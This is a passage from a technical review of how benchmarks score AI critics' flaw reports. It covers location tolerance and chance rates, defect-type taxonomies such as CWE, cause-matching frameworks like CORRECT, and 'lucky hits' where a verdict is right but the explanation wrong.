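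People often disagree about which step in a solution is the first wrong one. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution had an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In the main study, physicists and a panel of language models labeled the solutions independently. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

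The rule ignores every later error, however serious. In the example, a critic that reports only step 7 gets no credit, even though that step contains the error that ruined the answer. The first error may also be harmless. Of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error on the way, only two had a serious gap in the argument for that answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an approach or repaired it later. Other benchmarks use different criteria. For mathematical proofs, *FaithSieve* (2026) looks for the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, so a false remark that the proof never uses might not count. Yeadon and colleagues largely exclude omissions, counting a skipped derivation as an error only if it leads to a false statement.

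*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, keeps the later errors but labels them differently. If a model wrongly claims to hear a dog bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer, annotators also mark the later step as incorrect, but record it as the same error carried forward. A step that only repeats the claim counts as correct. In our Python example, line 2 would be the source and line 6 the consequence. Report C would then have marked a recorded part of the flaw, but under the first-wrong-step rule it would have missed.

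### Looser rules and lucky hits

An evaluator who thinks requiring one exact location is too strict can accept several locations, use a larger unit, allow some distance between the reported and reference locations, or drop the location test. The first three options also make it easier to match a flaw by chance.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If *k* of the *n* lines in a function count as a hit, one random mark succeeds with probability *k*/*n*. A critic that marks *m* different lines at random gets at least one hit with probability

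1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* lines from *n*. The median function in the SBVUL set has 96 lines, and the critics proposed about four to six candidates in each vulnerable function. The table assumes one reference line, not too close to either end of the function.

| What counts as a hit | One random mark | Five random marks |
|---|---|---|
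| The same line | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Within one line | 3.1% | 15.0% |
| Within five lines | 11.5% | 46.3% |
| The same 12-line block | 12.5% | 49.5% |
| The same function | 100% | 100% |

With a tolerance of five lines, a critic that makes five guesses per function without reading the code finds almost half of the flaws. The difficulty of guessing a location depends on the number of units to choose from, not their size. Naming the right function shows no skill if the critic was given only one function, but guessing one of three faulty files in a repository of 300 is as hard as guessing the right line out of a hundred.

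For a whole test set, the evaluator has to average each work's chance of a correct guess, not the works' lengths, because short works raise the score of a critic that guesses. Naagarajan and Streif give the chance rate for naming a single step as the mean of 1/*n* over all runs, where *n* is the number of steps in a run. Two runs of 4 and 20 steps have chances of 25% and 5%, so the chance rate is 15%, while 1 divided by their average length is 8%.

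Tests in which critics must find the step where a team of AI agents went wrong commonly allow a tolerance, accepting an answer within a set number of steps of the reference. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defends this because a developer often needs only a range of steps to search. The study left out runs of at most ten steps, where a tolerance would inflate the scores. On the longer runs, checking the log step by step scored highest with a tolerance of zero or one, but reading the whole log at once caught up as the tolerance grew.

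Yeadon and colleagues tested whether their critics' near misses were more than luck. Accepting a neighboring step raised the average score from 26% to 37%, a gain of 11 points. But it would have raised the score of randomly placed marks by nearly 14. They therefore also calculated

skill = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for random placement and 1 for a perfect critic. It was 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 with the tolerance, so the looser rule had made the critics look better without revealing any extra ability. A tolerance also has little to do with how flaws spread. Report C is four lines from the mistake, but in a larger program it could be four hundred.

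An evaluator can ask which agent was at fault instead of which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts more than once, so a critic can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the agent at fault took 5 of 12 steps, a step picked at random belongs to that agent 42% of the time but is the exact step only 8% of the time. The choice of unit can also change which test looks harder. The best version of *FALAT* (2026), a system for tracing such failures, named the right step in 46% of runs by automatically designed teams and 29% of runs by hand-designed ones, but it named the right agent in 68% and 73%, respectively.

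**Accepting several places** suits report C best, because an evaluator can list both line 2 and line 6. It also suits flaws that are spread across several statements. Pearson and colleagues report that about three quarters of real bug fixes touch more than one statement. They scored tools by when they had found any one of the faulty statements, half of them, or all of them, and the tools compared much the same under all three methods.

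It is hard to decide which places belong on the list. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently judged every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed for a failure, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. Some of the disagreement reflects different views of how the agents should have worked, such as whether they should have searched the web before writing code, and some may be carelessness. If every step that anyone blamed were accepted, critics would often match one by luck, so the researchers rank the steps by how many experts blamed them and give a critic more credit for putting the widely blamed ones first.

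**No location test.** CORRECT, an evaluation framework for vulnerability detectors, accepts a report if its explanation is right, whatever line it marks. Pinzger and colleagues do test the line, and for each version of their system they found between 30 and 84 reports that named the right cause at another line. Like report C, these all count as false positives under a strict location test. Without the test, nobody has to invent a place for an omission, and the researchers might have been able to keep their four discarded pairs. But the score then depends entirely on how well the matcher compares explanations. And if a programmer has forgotten the same check in three functions, an explanation without a location doesn't show which of the three flaws the critic has found.

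## Must the report name the same type of defect?

If a location test accepts too many wrong reports, an evaluator can also ask the critic for the type of defect. The critic picks a label from a fixed list, and a program checks whether it is the same as the reference flaw's label. In our Python example, the reference label is "shared mutable object". Report B marks the right line but warns of an error for negative numbers, so its label would be something like "invalid input", and it would no longer match.

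Such a list is a *taxonomy*, and the large ones are usually hierarchies. In W3C's description of the MQM scheme for translation errors, mistranslation is a subtype of accuracy. For software, the most common taxonomy is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. It has over 900 types. Its four levels, from most abstract to most specific, are Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. One Variant is CWE-416, "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. Its parent is CWE-825, the use of an expired pointer. The hierarchy continues up through CWE-119 (errors at the bounds of a memory buffer) and CWE-118 to the Pillar CWE-664, which covers any failure to control a resource over its lifetime.

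### Overlap that counts only if the labels agree

*SemEval-2021 Task 6*, a contest that Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) organized, combined the label test with partial credit for overlap. Programs marked spans in the text of internet memes and labeled each with one of 20 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or name calling. The credit for a reported span and a reference span is

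credit = (shared characters / *h*) × δ

where δ is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't. Precision and recall then follow as under MPP, with *h* as the length of the reported span for precision and of the reference span for recall, except that one span can earn credit from several pairs. In the organizers' example, the reference marks "stupid and petty" (16 characters) as loaded language. A program that marks six of those characters with the same label earns 6/16 toward recall. With any other label it would earn nothing.

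In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) call a score *hard* if it requires matching labels and *soft* if it doesn't. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to character totals. Requiring matching labels can only lower a score, so the hard score is never higher than the soft one.

That ceiling can be low. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had crowd workers check short hotel advertisements that an LLM had written from longer descriptions. The workers marked each faulty span as incorrect (it contradicts the description), misleading (it takes something out of context) or non-checkable (the description doesn't mention it). Two workers annotated each text, giving two sets of marks, A and B. The table shows F1 scores against set A. The last column, calculated from the other two,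 is the share of the soft score that remains when the labels must also match.

| Scored against human set A | Soft F1 | Hard F1 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human set B, longer descriptions | 0.340 | 0.199 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, longer descriptions | 0.192 | 0.092 | 48% |
| Human set B, shorter descriptions | 0.284 | 0.106 | 37% |
| GPT-4o, shorter descriptions | 0.270 | 0.147 | 54% |

On the longer descriptions, the two groups of people mostly marked different text, which removes two thirds of the possible score before the label test. Requiring the same label then removes about 40% of the rest. On the shorter descriptions, requiring the same label keeps only 37% of the human overlap. Two people picking at random among three equally common types would keep 33%, so the labels there were close to random.

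Requiring the types to match also changes whether the second set of people or GPT-4o scores higher. On the shorter descriptions, the people score slightly higher than GPT-4o on overlap but lower once the type must agree. With set B as the reference, GPT-4o is ahead on overlap (0.289 to 0.284) but behind on the hard score (0.104 to 0.106). These gaps are too small to support a ranking in either direction.

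Some of the disagreement comes from careless work. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of 60 marked spans. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and subjective judgments. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what trained raters could do.

### How often people choose the same label

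Professional annotators do better on location, but they also disagree on types. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation from the 2023 WMT contest. When one shared character was enough for a match, the human F1 was 0.51. When the category also had to agree, it was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.36 for omission, 0.19 for awkward phrasing, 0.18 for grammar and zero for register (the level of formality). These lower figures reflect both disagreement over labels and errors that only one rater noticed.

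Even the same person may label the same error differently on another occasion. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had annotators mark translations both one at a time and in side-by-side pairs. When they marked the same error both times, they sometimes gave it a different category, more often in Chinese–English than in English–German.

To separate labeling from noticing, two people have to label the same item. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu et al., 2026) had pairs of native speakers judge 4,246 LLM answers to riddles. These were not critiques, so the result is only indirect evidence about flaws. The speakers' kappa was 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.31 on which of 13 response types it belonged to, or 0.41 with partial credit when the two chosen types carried the same score. The guidelines left room for interpretation, for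 example over whether a wrong answer was "hallucinated" or had the "right category, wrong entity". LLM judges did about as badly on types, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.52. The paper therefore uses the types only to describe the errors.

Kasner and colleagues had LLMs and people mark errors in texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, and persuasion techniques in news articles. They then checked samples of the marks by hand. Of 108 human marks on the generated texts, they judged 49 correct and another 17 wrong only in their category. The LLM marks that they judged correct had a 51% overlap with the human marks when category was ignored, but only 24% when the category had to match. Requiring the same category therefore removed more than half of the agreement on correct reports.

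The loss was larger on the task with more types. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard score was 67% of its soft F1 on the generated texts, which had six error types, but 40% on the news articles, which had 18 techniques. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the number of types may not explain the whole difference. The models also ranked differently on the two scores. On the generated texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest soft F1 of six models (0.462) but only the third-highest hard score (0.277), behind o3-mini (0.330) and Claude.

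### What the label test catches and what it misses

Despite these problems, a label test has two advantages. It takes almost no compute, since a program can compare two labels without an LLM judge, and it rejects many of the accidental overlaps that a one-character rule accepts.

Requiring the same type of defect helps most when several flaws share a location. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recorded 841 errors in 148 logs of AI agents, but at only 575 different steps, so a critic that names one of these steps has often not shown which error it means. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report critics' results on these logs in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. On the logs of agents that research answers to questions, 53.5% of the steps that OpenAI's o3 flagged held a recorded error, compared with 29.2% for GPT-5.4. But only 9.2% of o3's reports had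 both the right step and the right error category, compared with 14.6% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who scored location alone would therefore have preferred o3, although GPT-5.4 is the better choice for someone who needs to know what went wrong.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-5.4's scores leave out the 6% of logs that were too long for it. Type matching is also less automatic when a critic doesn't use the benchmark's labels. Madvil and colleagues, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, built a system that writes explanations, so they needed another LLM to translate these into TRAIL's categories before scoring. The system scored 82.3% on location and 61.6% on location and type together. A translation error would look like an error by the critic.

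A report can also name the right type of defect but explain it wrongly. Suppose another critic correctly marks line 2 of the Python example and correctly chooses "shared mutable object", but writes, "Every call to `make_rows` returns the same list, so two tables will share their rows." This is false, since each call builds a new list and only the rows within one table are shared. A programmer who believed the explanation might copy the table after each call and leave the bug in place.

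The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct report, is common when categories overlap. *RedCoder* (2025), a system for provoking code-writing models into producing vulnerable code, gives the example of CWE-78 (injecting a command into the operating system) and CWE-88 (injecting an argument into a command), which can both occur in the same piece of code. A matcher that accepts only the recorded CWE number will reject a correct report that names the other. *RedCoder* avoids this by counting any detected weakness, so it does not test the type.

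The recorded label may also be wrong. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), Zibaeirad and Vieira built a benchmark from Linux kernel flaws and found that about 31% of the samples it shares with widely used datasets were misclassified. *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (Help Net Security, 2026), an interview about the CWE program, describes newly assigned types as more precise than before but still uneven in quality.

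### Accepting a nearby type

If a flaw belongs to several types, the evaluator can record all of them and decide how many the critic must name. *Streamlining Security Vulnerability Triage with Large Language Models* (2025) reports two versions of the test. Under *prediction equality*, the critic's set of types must match the recorded set exactly. Under *prediction coverage*, the types the critic names need only be in the recorded set. A critic that names only CWE-78 for a flaw recorded as both CWE-78 and CWE-88 passes only the second test.

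A looser rule accepts a report if any one of its labels is right, which rewards a critic for listing as many types as possible. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) applied this rule to two conventional security scanners. It barely changed the scanners' scores because the true type was rarely among the extra labels.

Labels can also differ only in how specific they are. In *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips*, MITRE advises using Base or Variant types whenever possible, but many older records have a general type. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) found that many of its model's apparent errors were of this kind, such as CWE-121 (an overflow in a particular region of memory, the stack) where the record had the general CWE-119. It therefore also reports a score that counts a parent or child of the recorded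 type as correct, and warns that such scores aren't comparable with strict ones.

*From SFT to RL* (2026) accepts the recorded type or its direct parent, but nothing further up. Zibaeirad and Vieira instead measure the distance between the critic's type and the recorded type, counting the steps up from the critic's type to their nearest shared ancestor and then down to the recorded type. Adnan and Kuhn multiply the distance by a factor that depends on the kind of error: 2.0 if the critic's type is too general, 1.8 if it is on another branch, and between 1.1 and 1.8 if it is too specific. The table applies these rules to a flaw recorded as CWE-416.

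| Critic's type | Exact type | Type or direct parent | Same pillar | Distance | Adnan and Kuhn's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-416, use after free | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| CWE-825, expired pointer | no | yes | yes | 1 | 2.0 |
| CWE-415, double free | no | no | yes | 2 | 3.6 |
| CWE-119, memory buffer bounds | no | no | yes | 2 | 4.0 |
| CWE-664, resource lifetime | no | no | yes | 4 | 8.0 |

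"Double free" (releasing the same memory twice) and "memory buffer bounds" are equally far from the recorded type. Adnan and Kuhn penalize the second label more because it is more general and gives a programmer less to act on. That seems reasonable, but a vague label arguably does less harm than a specific false one, which would send the programmer looking for a second release that doesn't exist. Adnan and Kuhn chose the penalty factors themselves and didn't test whether programmers find the lower-penalty labels more useful.

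A predicted type can be far from the recorded type even when the error is called "lateral", meaning that the two types are on different branches under a shared ancestor. Across the eight models that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested without extra training, 86.5% of the predicted types for recent flaws were lateral errors and 4.2% were exact matches. Qwen3-Coder's predictions were on average 6.22 steps from the recorded type, which is close to the average of 6.26 steps that Adnan and Kuhn calculate between any two connected types in their own, similar graph.

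The crudest way to loosen the test is to merge all the types under each pillar, which makes critics look much better. On the recent flaws, StarCoder2 named the right pillar 61.0% of the time, although its first choice was never the exact type. But 60.2% of those flaws belong to CWE-664, so a program that always answered "CWE-664" would have done almost as well. When Zibaeirad and Vieira gave every pillar equal weight, the best model scored 23.8%. An evaluator who merges categories should publish the score of such a constant guess alongside the critics' scores.

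## Must the report give the same cause?

An evaluator can catch a report with the right label but the wrong explanation by comparing the critic's explanation with the recorded cause. In the Python example, reports A and C pass this test. Report B fails because it wrongly warns about negative numbers, even though it marks the right line.

Report B is a case of *right place, wrong reason*. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a C function as vulnerable. The bug was a call to `strncpy`, which copies text and here could read beyond the memory it was meant to read. But the model attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A programmer who trusted the report would have changed `sprintf` and left the bug in place.

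### How CORRECT compares explanations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, built the CORRECT framework to catch such cases, and later studies have reused it. They collected 2,000 functions with known vulnerabilities, each paired with its repaired version, and tested 13 language models on 400 of the pairs. The critic sees one version at a time, along with the functions and definitions that version depends on. Because the prompt also describes the right type of vulnerability and comments in the code mark the statements connected with it, the test is mainly whether the critic can work out the cause.

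An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then reads the critic's explanation alongside the public description of the vulnerability, its type, the commit message and the code change that fixed it. For a vulnerable function, the explanation matches if it includes the documented flaw, even if it also makes unrelated complaints. For a patched function, the judge decides whether the critic still alleges the repaired flaw or objects to a line that the patch added.

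| Function | Critic's verdict | Flaw in the explanation | Lenient mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | The documented one | True positive | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Only others | False negative | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | None | False negative | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | None | True negative | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | The repaired one | False positive | False positive |
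| Patched | Vulnerable | Only others | True negative | Critic tries again |

A true negative here is a patched function in which the critic does not report the repaired flaw. The two modes treat vulnerable functions identically and differ only in the last row. In strict mode, the evaluator tells the critic to ignore the flaws it has just reported and look again, up to four times. If the critic then reports the repaired flaw, that counts as a false positive. This is meant to stop a prominent but unrelated complaint from hiding that the critic also misjudges the repair.

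The extra rounds change few results. The first altered 10.3% of cases and the fourth 1.5%. Zhu, Li and colleagues chose the lenient mode in *VulInstruct* (2025) partly for this reason. They also found strict mode unsuitable for systems that depend on carefully designed instructions, because telling such a system to disregard its own findings disrupts it.

Accepting any explanation that includes the documented flaw works best when the critic has to judge both the vulnerable function and its patched version correctly. A critic that listed every common bug in C would get many true positives on the vulnerable functions, but it would also get false positives on the patched ones. The best model in Li and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1, got both functions right in 37% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right on labels alone, and fewer if it also had to explain the flaw.

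### How often the verdict is right and the reason wrong

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, measured this for a system of two AI agents, one of which plans the search for a vulnerability while the other reads the project's files. They tested it on 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions, with three different models as the planner. For comparison, they gave the same models only the function itself. Whenever a critic flagged a vulnerable function, GPT-4.1 compared the critic's analysis with the documented vulnerability on four points: its type, the code involved, the root cause and the way an attacker could exploit it. Sun and Meng call a correct verdict with an inaccurate explanation a *lucky hit*:

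lucky hit rate = flagged vulnerable functions with an inaccurate explanation / all flagged vulnerable functions

| Model | Setting | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 100 | Explained correctly | Lucky hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% |
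| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% |

With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a recall of 80% by verdict and GPT-5.2 has 53%, but each explains 36 vulnerabilities correctly. DeepSeek's higher recall therefore comes entirely from lucky hits, where the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong. The lucky hit rate can also mislead if an evaluator reports it alone. DREA raised DeepSeek's rate from 41% to 55%, but it also raised the number of correctly explained vulnerabilities from 23 to 36. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional functions DeepSeek flagged with DREA were harder to explain.

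In a larger test, Lu and colleagues had ten language models judge 114 vulnerable functions and their patched versions, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of vulnerability, for a total of 4,560 answers. Human experts had verified the recorded cause of each vulnerability, and GPT-5 compared the models' explanations with it. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type. In one extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

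The 30.3% includes patched functions that a model rightly called safe for a wrong reason. The critic reported no flaw in those cases, so the figure is not a lucky hit rate in Sun and Meng's sense. The models' verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time, so guessing alone could account for many of the correct ones. In both studies the judges agreed with human raters in more than 90% of the cases checked, so judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

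Wrong reasons are much rarer in some other tests. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review short hardware designs written in Verilog. The models correctly flagged a faulty design 1,309 times, and named the real defect in 94% of those cases. Even GPT-4.1, which wrongly rejected 59% of the correct designs, gave a false reason for only eight or nine of the roughly 112 faulty designs it flagged. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%.

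The difference is probably due in part to Mahmud's critics having a specification of what each design should do. Zhu and colleagues argue that critics of vulnerable code usually lack one, because developers rarely write down what safe behavior requires. A critic that doesn't know what the code should do can think of many plausible faults.

A test outside programming also suggests that more information helps a model identify the right cause. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether language models notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. When Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers in a pilot but gave the right reason for just 11. When it could read both standards, it objected to 43 of 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason for all 43.

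Comparing causes changes the score most when the location is coarse. In the tests by Sun and Meng and by Lu and colleagues, the right place is a whole function, which may contain many things to object to. The critics that Pinzger and colleagues tested had to mark single statements. When a critic confirmed a statement on the list of exploitable ones, the LLM judge accepted its explanation 94% to 99% of the time. So a critic that finds the exact statement an attacker would exploit has usually understood why it is dangerous.

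An explanation can also give the right cause but contain false statements. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts check what four language models wrote about 64 pairs of functions. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This figure is compatible with the 30.3%, because Lu and colleagues' judge compares only the root cause and does not penalize mistakes in the intermediate steps.

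### The same results under three rules

Pinzger and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters by scoring the same output in three ways. A critic gets each of the 200 pairs of functions right or wrong under these rules:

- *Label only*: the critic must flag the vulnerable function and not the patched one.
- *Right reason*: in addition, at least one report on the vulnerable function must mark a listed statement and give the right cause.
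- *Lenient CORRECT*: a report on the vulnerable function must give the right cause, at any line. A report on the patched function counts against the critic only if it alleges the repaired flaw.

| Model and reasoning effort | Label only | Right reason | Lenient CORRECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, highest | 84 | 73 | 151 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 78 | 65 | 135 |
| DeepSeek V4.1, high | 59 | 42 | 115 |
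| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 52 | 44 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.8, medium | 47 | 35 | 54 |

At its highest effort, Opus 5.5 gets 42% of the pairs right by label, 36.5% under the right-reason rule, which also requires the right place and cause, and 75.5% under lenient CORRECT. The right-reason rule can never give a higher score than the label rule because it only adds a condition. Lenient CORRECT can, because it adds a condition for the vulnerable function but removes one for the patched function, and here the removal has the larger effect.

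Opus 5.5 flagged both versions of the function in 103 pairs, and the label rule counts all of these as failures. Lenient CORRECT counts such a pair as a success if the critic explains the original flaw correctly and raises only other issues in the patched version. Since Opus 5.5 had 84 correct pairs by label, at least 67 of its 151 successes under lenient CORRECT must be pairs in which it flagged both versions. In each of these, a programmer who had already fixed the documented flaw would still get a warning about the function, which might point to another real vulnerability or be a false alarm.

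The ranking of DeepSeek V4.1 and Sonnet 5.5 also depends on which of the three rules is used. DeepSeek gets 59 pairs right to Sonnet's 52 when only the labels must be correct, but 42 to Sonnet's 44 when the place and cause must also be correct. DeepSeek flagged 167 of the 200 vulnerable functions, while Sonnet flagged 117. A critic that flags more functions has more chances to be right by accident. DeepSeek had no correct report in 54 of the functions it flagged, compared with 31 for Sonnet.

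The difference of two pairs is too small to show that Sonnet is better, especially as Pinzger and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But DeepSeek's lead on labels clearly came partly from labels it got right for the wrong reasons. It leads again under lenient CORRECT, by 115 to 85, because most of the many flaws it reports in patched functions don't count against it under that rule.

### How specific must the cause be?

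Report E, "This function may have a problem with lists", is true but would not help a programmer find the bug, and few evaluators would accept it as the same cause. Lu and colleagues instruct their judge to reject explanations that are generic or that name the wrong variable, function, path or check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a similar rule for models that compare a correct answer with one containing a planted error. The model gets credit only if it points out the specific error, not if it just says the other answer is more accurate.

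A vague explanation is still different from a false one. Zhu and colleagues examined 50 vulnerable functions that a model called ReVD had flagged correctly but explained badly:

| What was wrong with the explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong family of vulnerability | 30% |
| Too general, such as "potential memory safety issues" | 26% |
| Closely related but wrong type | 20% |
| Right type, wrong mechanism | 14% |
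| No explanation, or another error | 10% |

So about a quarter of the failures were too vague to be clearly wrong. A binary rule groups them with explanations that would send a programmer to the wrong part of the code. Mahmud instead sorts explanations into three categories: grounded (naming the real defect), spurious (alleging a defect that does not exist), and vague. This seems better because a vague report mostly wastes the reader's time, while a spurious one can lead to a harmful change.

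Some vague explanations also look specific. Sun and Meng noticed that their critics often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause when they failed to explain a vulnerability. More careful input checking would prevent many vulnerabilities, so this phrase can sound right even when the actual problem is, say, a missing permission check.

One test for specificity is whether the explanation would still apply after the repair. Once each row in the Python example is a separate list, report A is false, while report E is as true as before. The test is not enough by itself, because "Line 2 does not do what the programmer wants" also becomes false after the repair but doesn't explain the flaw.

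The record of the reference flaw limits how specific the matcher can be. If the record says only that a program mishandles memory, the matcher cannot distinguish a precise, correct explanation from a precise but mistaken one. Lu and colleagues considered public descriptions of vulnerabilities too brief for this purpose, so they had GPT-5 write a fuller account of each cause from the code change, the bug reports and the developers' discussions. However, using a fuller record risks having the matcher reject a good explanation because it omits an unnecessary detail.

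### Where must the two accounts meet?

A bug is often a chain of events, and two people can describe different parts of it. Li and colleagues give the example of a C function that assembles a message. The chain has three steps:

1. The variable that holds the message's length is too small, so it overflows when the message exceeds 64 kilobytes.
2. Because the length is now wrong, the program reserves too little memory.
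3. The program copies text into that memory and writes past the end.

The official type of this vulnerability is an out-of-bounds write, which is step 3, but the patch changes the variable in step 1. A critic that reported only the overflow and one that reported only the bad write would be describing the same bug. CORRECT's judge is given both the public description and the patch, and could reasonably accept either report. Lu and colleagues define a root cause more strictly, as an explanation that connects the triggering condition to the vulnerable operation. Their judge rejects an answer that omits an essential link, so it would probably reject a report of only the bad write.

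Requiring the whole chain penalizes brief reviewers, but accepting any shared step is risky because different bugs can end the same way. Hu and colleagues describe a function that removes an entry from a cache. When no other part of the program needs the entry, the function frees the memory that holds the entry and its name, and then tries to write the name to a log. A language model correctly reported that the function used memory after freeing it. But it wrongly concluded from an outdated comment that an earlier call had already freed the entry, and it identified the error as the next line, which reads the entry's counter. A judge that compared only the conclusions would accept this report because the function, entry and type of vulnerability are right, even though the model was wrong about both where the program freed the memory and where it misused it.

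Reports A and C in the Python example start from different lines, A from the one that creates the rows and C from the one that changes them, but they agree on a more useful fact, that the rows are the same list. This fact connects the mistake to the damage. A report that said only "the new entry appears in every row" would also be true, but it would describe a symptom that the programmer may already have noticed.

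### What if the critic finds a different real flaw?

Suppose a critic marks line 2 and writes, "This multiplication raises an error when `n` is 2.5." Unlike report B, this is true, and a programmer might want to know it. But it isn't the recorded cause, so a matcher that compares causes rejects it, as it does B. Sun and Meng say they count a plausible but different vulnerability as inaccurate reasoning. If the critic reports such a vulnerability in a patched function, Sun and Meng count a false positive, although they acknowledge that the function is only known to be free of the documented flaw.

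The usual argument for not crediting a different flaw, even a real one, is that the test measures recall of documented flaws. If the list holds 100 vulnerabilities, the score is how many of those the critic found. Without this restriction, a critic could get credit for almost any long function by pointing out some minor weakness in it.

This is a good answer for recall, but it doesn't show that the critic reasoned badly. Some of Sun and Meng's lucky hits may accurately describe flaws that nobody had documented. Their rates of 26% to 55% measure how often critics missed the documented flaw in a function they had flagged, and the share with faulty reasoning could be lower.

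In lenient mode, Li and colleagues ignore additional complaints when scoring the critic, so that gaps in the list don't lower its precision. They argue that a judge often can't tell whether such a complaint is reasonable. In the message function, for instance, GPT-4o flagged that the program would read too far if its input were shorter than 12 bytes. The rest of the program guarantees that the input is long enough, but GPT-4o had no way to determine this.

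Ignoring these complaints can make a critic's false-alarm rate look lower than it is. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Claude objected to 19 of 48 correct answers when given both texts, but never objected that the cited standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate is zero if only that objection counts and 40% if any objection does. To find out how many of the extra complaints are real, an evaluator has to check them separately. Mahmud did part of this by having a person review every explanation that the LLM judges had labeled spurious.

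## Can a proposed fix show that the right flaw was found?

Report D from the first section contains the recorded fix, `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`, without explanation. A matcher that compares causes has nothing to compare, but it would be odd to say the critic missed the bug. Evaluators also like fixes because a program can often check them.

An evaluator can use fixes for matching in four ways:

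- compare the critic's fix with the recorded fix as text;
- apply the critic's fix and run tests;
- give the critique to a model and check whether the model's correction succeeds;
- ask the critic for an input that demonstrates the flaw, and check whether the recorded fix stops it from working.

### Comparing fixes as text

Comparing the text of a proposed fix with the recorded fix works when there is only one reasonable correction. If the reference flaw is "50 g" of aspirin, a program can check that the critic wrote "50 mg". But most flaws in code have many valid fixes. A three-line loop that appends a new list `n` times is as good as the recorded fix but shares little text with it. `return [[] for _ in range(n - 1)]` is almost identical to the recorded fix but returns one row too few.

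Text comparison does no better on explanations. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a function accessed the contents of a list's rows before checking that they were rows. On a scale of 0 to 100, the two comments scored 7 for similarity on a measure of shared word sequences and 55 on a measure meant to capture meaning.

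### Applying the fix and running tests

For the Python example, an evaluator could start by testing that `add_entry(3, 0, "x")` returns `[["x"], [], []]`. The original code fails this test. Any fix that makes the rows separate lists will pass, however the critic wrote it.

The alternative repair to line 6, `rows[i] = rows[i] + [entry]`, also removes the symptom that the test checks for. But it leaves line 2 unchanged, so the next function that uses `make_rows` may have the same bug. Catching this requires a second test that calls `make_rows` directly.

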